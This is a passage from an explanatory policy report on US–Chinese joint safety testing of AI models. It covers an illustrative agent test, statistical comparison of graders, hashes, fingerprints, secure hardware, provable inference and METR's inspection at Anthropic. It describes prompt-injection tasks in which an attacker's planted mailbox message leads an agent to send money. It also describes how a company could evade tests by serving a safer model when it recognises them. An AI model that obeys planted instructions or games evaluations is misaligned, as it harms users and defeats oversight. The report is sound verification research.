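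The agreement should renew automatically unless one side gives notice, and staff should be able to run approved tests without waiting for ministers to meet. Each team should keep a complete copy of the questions, software and logs that they have agreed to share. If the governments recalled their staff over a dispute about Taiwan or tariffs, each team could finish the test at home on an open-weight model, and they could compare results when they were allowed to talk again.

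## A joint American and Chinese test, step by step

This is an illustrative test that no government has proposed, and its scores are invented. An American team and a Chinese team each test the same two open-weight models, one from each country, to see how well they resist misuse. The teams build an agent on each model and give it 500 tasks in a simulated office with a fake mailbox and a fake bank account. In some tasks, the user asks for help with a fraud. In others, the user asks for something innocent, but an attacker has planted an instruction in a message in the mailbox. A response is unsafe if the agent helps with the fraud or follows the attacker's instruction, for example by sending money from the fake account.

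### The mandate and the tasks

The two governments first have to decide what their scientists may share. The September summit left them room to set up working groups, although the Chinese statement was only a page long and gave few details, as the Associated Press reported. A working group's mandate could be just as short if it named the two models, allowed the teams to exchange complete logs and set a publication date. A vaguer mandate, such as one permitting "exchanges on testing", would probably fail at the first practical request. The mandate is too vague if a scientist has to ask a ministry before sending each file.

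American lawyers should also clear the work before it starts. Bucknall and colleagues note that researchers may have to check foreign partners against sanctions lists and consult the Commerce Department's control list, which includes encryption software.

Next, the teams choose the tasks. Each team could write 400, half in English and half in Mandarin, and reject up to 50 of the other's without giving a reason. They would then draw 250 at random from each team's remaining tasks. Either team might write tasks around a known weakness in the other country's model, so they should also report the results separately by author. Suppose the Chinese model responds unsafely to 55 per cent of the American-written tasks and 35 per cent of the Chinese-written ones, while the American model does equally well on both. With 250 tasks in each half, chance would produce a gap of more than about 9 points only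 one time in 20. A 20-point gap that affects only the Chinese model therefore suggests that the American team wrote tasks to target it.

### A frozen protocol and separate runs

Before either team runs a test, both approve a single file that sets the method. After its 2024 pilot, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes warned that even the model version, numerical precision and hardware can change a score. Its members also discussed recording the plan before the test (pre-registration) and agreeing in advance how to report negative results.

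Both teams should use the same instructions, settings and simulated tools, because otherwise their results would differ for reasons unrelated to the models. But each team should grade the responses with its own staff and software, following the same written definition of "unsafe", so that a mistake in one program doesn't affect both sets of results.

A frozen protocol usually fails because someone makes a small change after seeing the first results, such as raising the output limit for a model that seems to be doing badly. To expose such changes, the software should record its version and number every run, including those that crash. A version that does not match the agreed file, or a gap in the numbering, needs an explanation.

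The teams then work separately, on their own machines, and don't share their scores. Each team starts with a public reference set, then runs each of the 500 tasks twice on each model, for a total of 2,000 runs. The first run gives the official score, and the second shows how much results vary when nothing has changed. The most likely problems are mundane, such as software that cuts off long answers, which usually shows up as responses that end mid-sentence. The 2024 pilot was much simpler and still took about two months of weekly meetings.

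### Exchanging the raw records

Each team computes a hash of its complete log and sends the hash to the other team. The teams exchange logs only after both hashes have arrived. This prevents either team from adjusting its results after seeing the other's.

The two teams can exchange complete logs or summaries. Security services are more likely to approve summaries, but if the teams' summaries differ, the teams cannot find out why. If a government insists on withholding some transcripts, its team should at least list the tasks they belong to. A few missing transcripts spread across the test would do little harm, but it would be a bad sign if most of them came from tasks that the other team had scored as unsafe.

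### Comparing 40 per cent with 46

Suppose the American team finds that the American model responded unsafely to 200 of the 500 tasks (40 per cent), and the Chinese team finds that it did so on 230 (46 per cent). Someone in Washington will suspect the Chinese team of marking the American model harshly.

If the teams had used two different sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be

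√(0.40 × 0.60/500 + 0.46 × 0.54/500) ≈ 0.031,

or 3.1 percentage points. The gap of 6 points is about 1.9 times that, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large between 5 and 6 per cent of the time. An official could reasonably call it bad luck.

But the formula overstates the role of luck, because it allows for the possibility that one team drew harder tasks, and both teams used the same ones. A better method is McNemar's test, which looks only at the tasks on which the teams disagree. Let *c* be the number of tasks that only the Chinese team scored as unsafe, and *b* the number that only the American team did. The gap is (*c* − *b*)/500. If neither team tends to find more unsafe responses than the other, the standard error of the gap is √(*b* + *c*)/500.

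The same 6-point gap can then mean very different things:

| Tasks on which the teams disagree | Unsafe only for the Chinese team | Unsafe only for the American team | Standard error (points) | Gap that chance exceeds 1 time in 20 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 65 | 35 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 150 | 90 | 60 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 246 | 138 | 108 | 3.1 | 6.1 |

The bottom row shows what to expect if the teams' results on a task were unrelated, and it gives the same standard error as the first formula. Two competent teams testing the same model should be much closer to the top row. In that row, a split as uneven as 40 to 10 would happen by chance about once in 40,000 tests, so the teams almost certainly did something differently.

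The teams should agree on what size of gap triggers an inquiry before they see any results. Three points, or 15 tasks, would be sensible. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large with 50 disagreements, but would do so about one time in eight with 100. A false alarm takes little time to resolve, because an inquiry only means reading transcripts together. Two people could read 50 in about a day, at ten minutes per transcript.

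A second trigger should catch disagreements that cancel out. Both teams could report 40 per cent and still disagree on 100 tasks, 50 in each direction. If each team's own two runs differ on only about 30 tasks, the model's randomness cannot account for the other 70.

The results for the Chinese model help distinguish strict grading from favouritism. If the Chinese team's figure is also about 6 points higher on that model, the team is probably applying a stricter standard to both models. If the team is harsher than the Americans on the American model and more lenient on the Chinese one, officials have better grounds to suspect favouritism.

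Suppose the inquiry finds that in 28 of the 40 tasks that only the Chinese team scored as unsafe, the agent ordered a transfer and then cancelled it. The Chinese team counted the order, while the American team looked at the outcome. If an order alone meets the written definition, the American total rises to 228, compared with 230 for the Chinese. The remaining 22 disagreements are split 12 to 10, which is consistent with chance. Both teams should publish the original scores alongside the corrected ones, so that nobody later mistakes the correction for a cover-up.

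The original gap mattered more for trust between the teams than for the model's users, because a bank would not let an agent pay its invoices at either figure.

### The neutral re-run and the agreed statement

A laboratory that both sides accept, probably Singapore's, now repeats part of the work. It has to choose a sample that neither team could have predicted. Each team can send a hash of a secret number and then reveal the number, and the sum of the two numbers determines the sample. Since neither team knows the other's number when it commits to its own, neither can control the result.

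Suppose a team falsified 30 of its 500 results, enough to move its score by 6 points. A random sample of 50 would include at least one false result 96 per cent of the time, and a sample of 100 would include one 99.9 per cent of the time. But the laboratory also has to recognise the result as false. Running the task again may not be enough, because a model sometimes gives a different answer even when the original result was reported honestly.

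With an open-weight model, it can instead feed the recorded response back through the model. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the next word or piece of a word that the model ranks as most likely. Small differences between machines can change the pick when two options are nearly tied, but a sentence written by a person will usually contain words the model ranked far down. Staff who do not know which team graded a response should also regrade the sample. If nearly all their disagreements with one team go in the same direction, that team's grading was probably biased.

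The teams should draft the final statement before the test, with blanks for the numbers, because it is easier to agree on neutral wording before anyone knows who will be embarrassed. It should name the exact versions, give both teams' scores and say how many tasks remain in dispute. It should also give a margin of error of about 4 points either way, since another 500 tasks of the same kind would produce a somewhat different score. Officials could still stall the statement by arguing over its wording instead of the transcripts, so the mandate can allow each team to publish its own scores if the two have not agreed within 30 days.

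### Replacing the open models with closed ones

If both companies keep their weights private, each team has to send its tasks to the other country's company and accept the replies it gets. That company could direct the testers to a more cautious model than the one its customers use. It could also accuse the testers of inventing a bad reply, and neither side could prove its case with an ordinary log.

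The cheapest check is to repeat some of the tasks through ordinary customer accounts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes this kind of repeat test among its methods. If the testers saw 20 per cent unsafe responses and customers get 40 per cent, 100 tasks in each setting would show the difference clearly. A subtle substitution is much harder to find. Detecting a change of 3 percentage points with 80 per cent reliability would take about 4,200 tasks in each setting, if the two settings used different tasks.

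*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a dishonest company might recognise the disguised tests from their wording or internet address and answer them with the safer model, though it says this may be difficult. American companies that bar users in China would also have to agree to let Chinese testers open anonymous accounts.

### Fingerprints

A company can publish a hash of its model's weights before the test without revealing anything about them. But a partner who cannot see the servers has to trust the company's claim that it computed the hash from the model its customers now use.

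*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes another kind of fingerprint, a compact code computed from the intermediate numbers that a model produces while it answers. In the paper's experiments, this code detected every unauthorised change to the model, the instructions or the numerical precision, with no false alarms, and it worked across different kinds of hardware. An exact hash of the same numbers would not work, because two machines running the same computation round them slightly differently.

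This method suits the open-weight test because the neutral laboratory could run the same model over the recorded text and compare the codes. With a closed model, the checker needs a copy of the weights, which the company refuses to give. A third party could hold the copy, but it would then become an attractive target for spies.

### Secure hardware

Some chips can run a program in a sealed area called a trusted execution environment, which is designed to keep the computer's owner from reading or altering what is inside. The chip computes a hash of the model's code and weights and signs the hash with a private key. An inspector can compare the signed hash from the test with one from the public service to check whether the same model ran in both.

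*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a further use for the hardware, which could hide the weights from the tester and the questions from the developer, and release only the final result. Researchers have built a prototype with existing equipment. The two sides would no longer have to choose between exposing the model and exposing the questions. But if only a score comes out, nobody can read the transcripts, and the two teams could never have traced their 6-point gap to the 28 cancelled transfers. A compromise would be to release the transcripts of disputed tasks to a few people both sides had approved.

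Rivals have more reason than friends to worry about the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says secure testing of this kind is nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations, but that existing hardware may not be secure enough for use between states. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can already report what it is running. According to noze's article *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the chip's guarantee doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks. A government that keeps the machine in its own building has the time and laboratories to carry out such an attack. Beijing would also have to trust keys controlled by an American manufacturer. Putting the machines in a third country, under seals from both sides, would help protect against physical attacks, but Beijing would still have to trust the manufacturer's keys.

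### Mathematical proofs

A cryptographic proof can show, without revealing a model's weights, that the model produced a particular reply, and the person checking the proof does not have to trust the company's hardware. Until recently, such proofs were impractical for large models. As late as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reported that the best methods were thousands of times slower than running the model.

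In November 2026 Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve, a much faster prototype. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one exact set of weights. For each reply it then produces a proof that those weights generated the text, and anyone can check the proof on an ordinary processor. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify rules on the pace of AI development.

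Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main figures for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters:

| Quantity | Measured figure |
|---|---|
| Preparing the commitment | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Speed of proving | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 |
| Size of one proof | 18.78 megabytes for a request of 1,024 tokens |
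| Time to check one proof | 17 to 21 seconds |
| Extra computing | 72 to 94 times that of running the model normally |

Proofs for 500 short questions would require modest time and storage. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that a batch of 24 requests takes a little under four minutes. At that rate, the whole set would take about 80 minutes on one chip and produce 9.4 gigabytes of proofs, which a partner could check in about two and a half hours.

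But FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, and an agent that reads emails and uses tools quickly exceeds that. The hacking exercises in the 2025 joint test allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Even without the limit, proving one attempt of that length at the same speed would take more than six hours, and 500 such attempts would take about 130 days on one chip.

To show that customers get the same model, the company would also have to prove some of the replies it sends them, using the same commitment. FlashProve builds its proofs after the model has answered, so an inspector could pick replies at random once the company had recorded them. If the company knew beforehand which replies the inspector would pick, it could use the approved model only for those. Proving one short reply in 1,000 would add 7 to 9 per cent to the company's computing.

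The proofs also have gaps. Razzaq's figures are for a version of Maverick that stores its weights in 4 bits each, while the ordinary service used for comparison ran an 8-bit version. If a company ran its proofs on one version and sold the other, the proofs would not cover the exact model it sold. They also would not cover any separate filters the company runs around the model, which can make a service much safer or less safe.

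The code may also contain mistakes. FlashProve's developers wrote one of its two checking programs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and proved that the protocol is sound. Pogorelec notes that the developers do not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, so someone still has to compare them by hand. Chinese specialists can do this themselves because the code is public, and it would be worth doing before any government relied on the result.

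Other teams are working on the same problem. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents ZK-DeepSeek, a version of the Chinese company's model adapted so that others could verify its output. *NANOZK* divides a model into layers and proves each one separately. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) aim to prove the entire process from question to answer. With several systems available, the two sides could choose one that neither of them wrote. They should be wary of speed claims that nobody can reproduce, though. The company Attestable announced 53 tokens a second for a smaller model, but noze found that, as of August 2026, it had released nothing that would let outsiders repeat the measurement.

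### Inspectors on site, and METR at Anthropic

The remaining method is to send inspectors, who could watch engineers compute the hash on the servers that handle customer requests and ask about anything that looked odd. Nobody has tried this between rivals, but a recent American case shows how much an invited inspector can learn.

METR, a California non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that by October the company was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic had also signed a White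 House accord in which AI firms promised to work with outside evaluators.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Readers cannot retrace most of the reasoning because, as METR disclosed, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could state its broadest conclusions freely, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

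The redactions may well have been justified. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that they made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. A company this worried about its American competitors would hardly show the same material to a Chinese inspector. METR says the public is left relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

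Access had other limits. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. It had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Bot Mutiny reports two pressures on the evaluators. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

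Still, the visit revealed something outsiders could not have found. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document called a factor above 2 plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An inspector who can compare what a company publishes with what it tells its own staff is useful, even if she cannot publish the full comparison. Horstmann's report on the Soviet polio trials was useful for a similar reason, although she could not answer every question.

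A test between rivals needs narrower rules on withholding evidence than METR's November assessment, in which Anthropic could remove any non-public information. The terms Anthropic announced in October for METR's risk assessments are a better starting point. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the company cannot veto publication and can demand redactions only in categories set beforehand, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. An American–Chinese agreement could also require a specialist from the neutral laboratory to read every withheld passage, and the joint statement to leave out any conclusion that depends mainly on evidence one side has not seen.

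### What could start now

The open-weight test needs no new technology. Both teams could download the models today, but they mainly lack a mandate that lets them exchange logs. Researchers could do some of the work without one. A university in each country could write practice tasks, run them on a public model and compare scores task by task, subject to the usual legal checks.

Closed models are further off, for different reasons in each case:

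| Check on a closed model | How far it has got | What it is waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat tests through customer accounts | Ready | Consent from the companies |
| Hash of the weights, computed in front of an inspector | Technically ready | Permission to enter the other country's data centres |
| Activity fingerprints | Tested by researchers | A holder of the weights whom both sides trust |
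| Secure hardware | On sale, with some uses still at the prototype stage | Protection against a state with physical access to the chips |
| Mathematical proofs of short replies | Working prototype | Checks of the code, and companies willing to use it |
| Mathematical proofs of an agent's work | Not yet practical | Much longer limits and lower costs |
| Inspectors who stay for weeks | Tried between an American company and an American non-profit | A political agreement, with rules on redaction |

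If a company agreed to a closed-model test next year, the best combination would be short questions with a proof for each reply, followed by repeat tests through customer accounts. This would be narrower than the test with agents, and a bank would learn little from it about whether to trust an agent with its payments. But each team could show that the replies were genuine without receiving the other's weights.

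The two governments could also work on the checking tools together. Bucknall and colleagues consider this kind of research one of the safer areas for rivals to cooperate in, and cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests. An AI version could begin with both sides trying to fool the same tool. Each team would secretly alter some replies from a public model, or substitute a different model for part of the run, and the other would try to find the changes. If a trick worked, both governments would learn about it before they relied on the tool.
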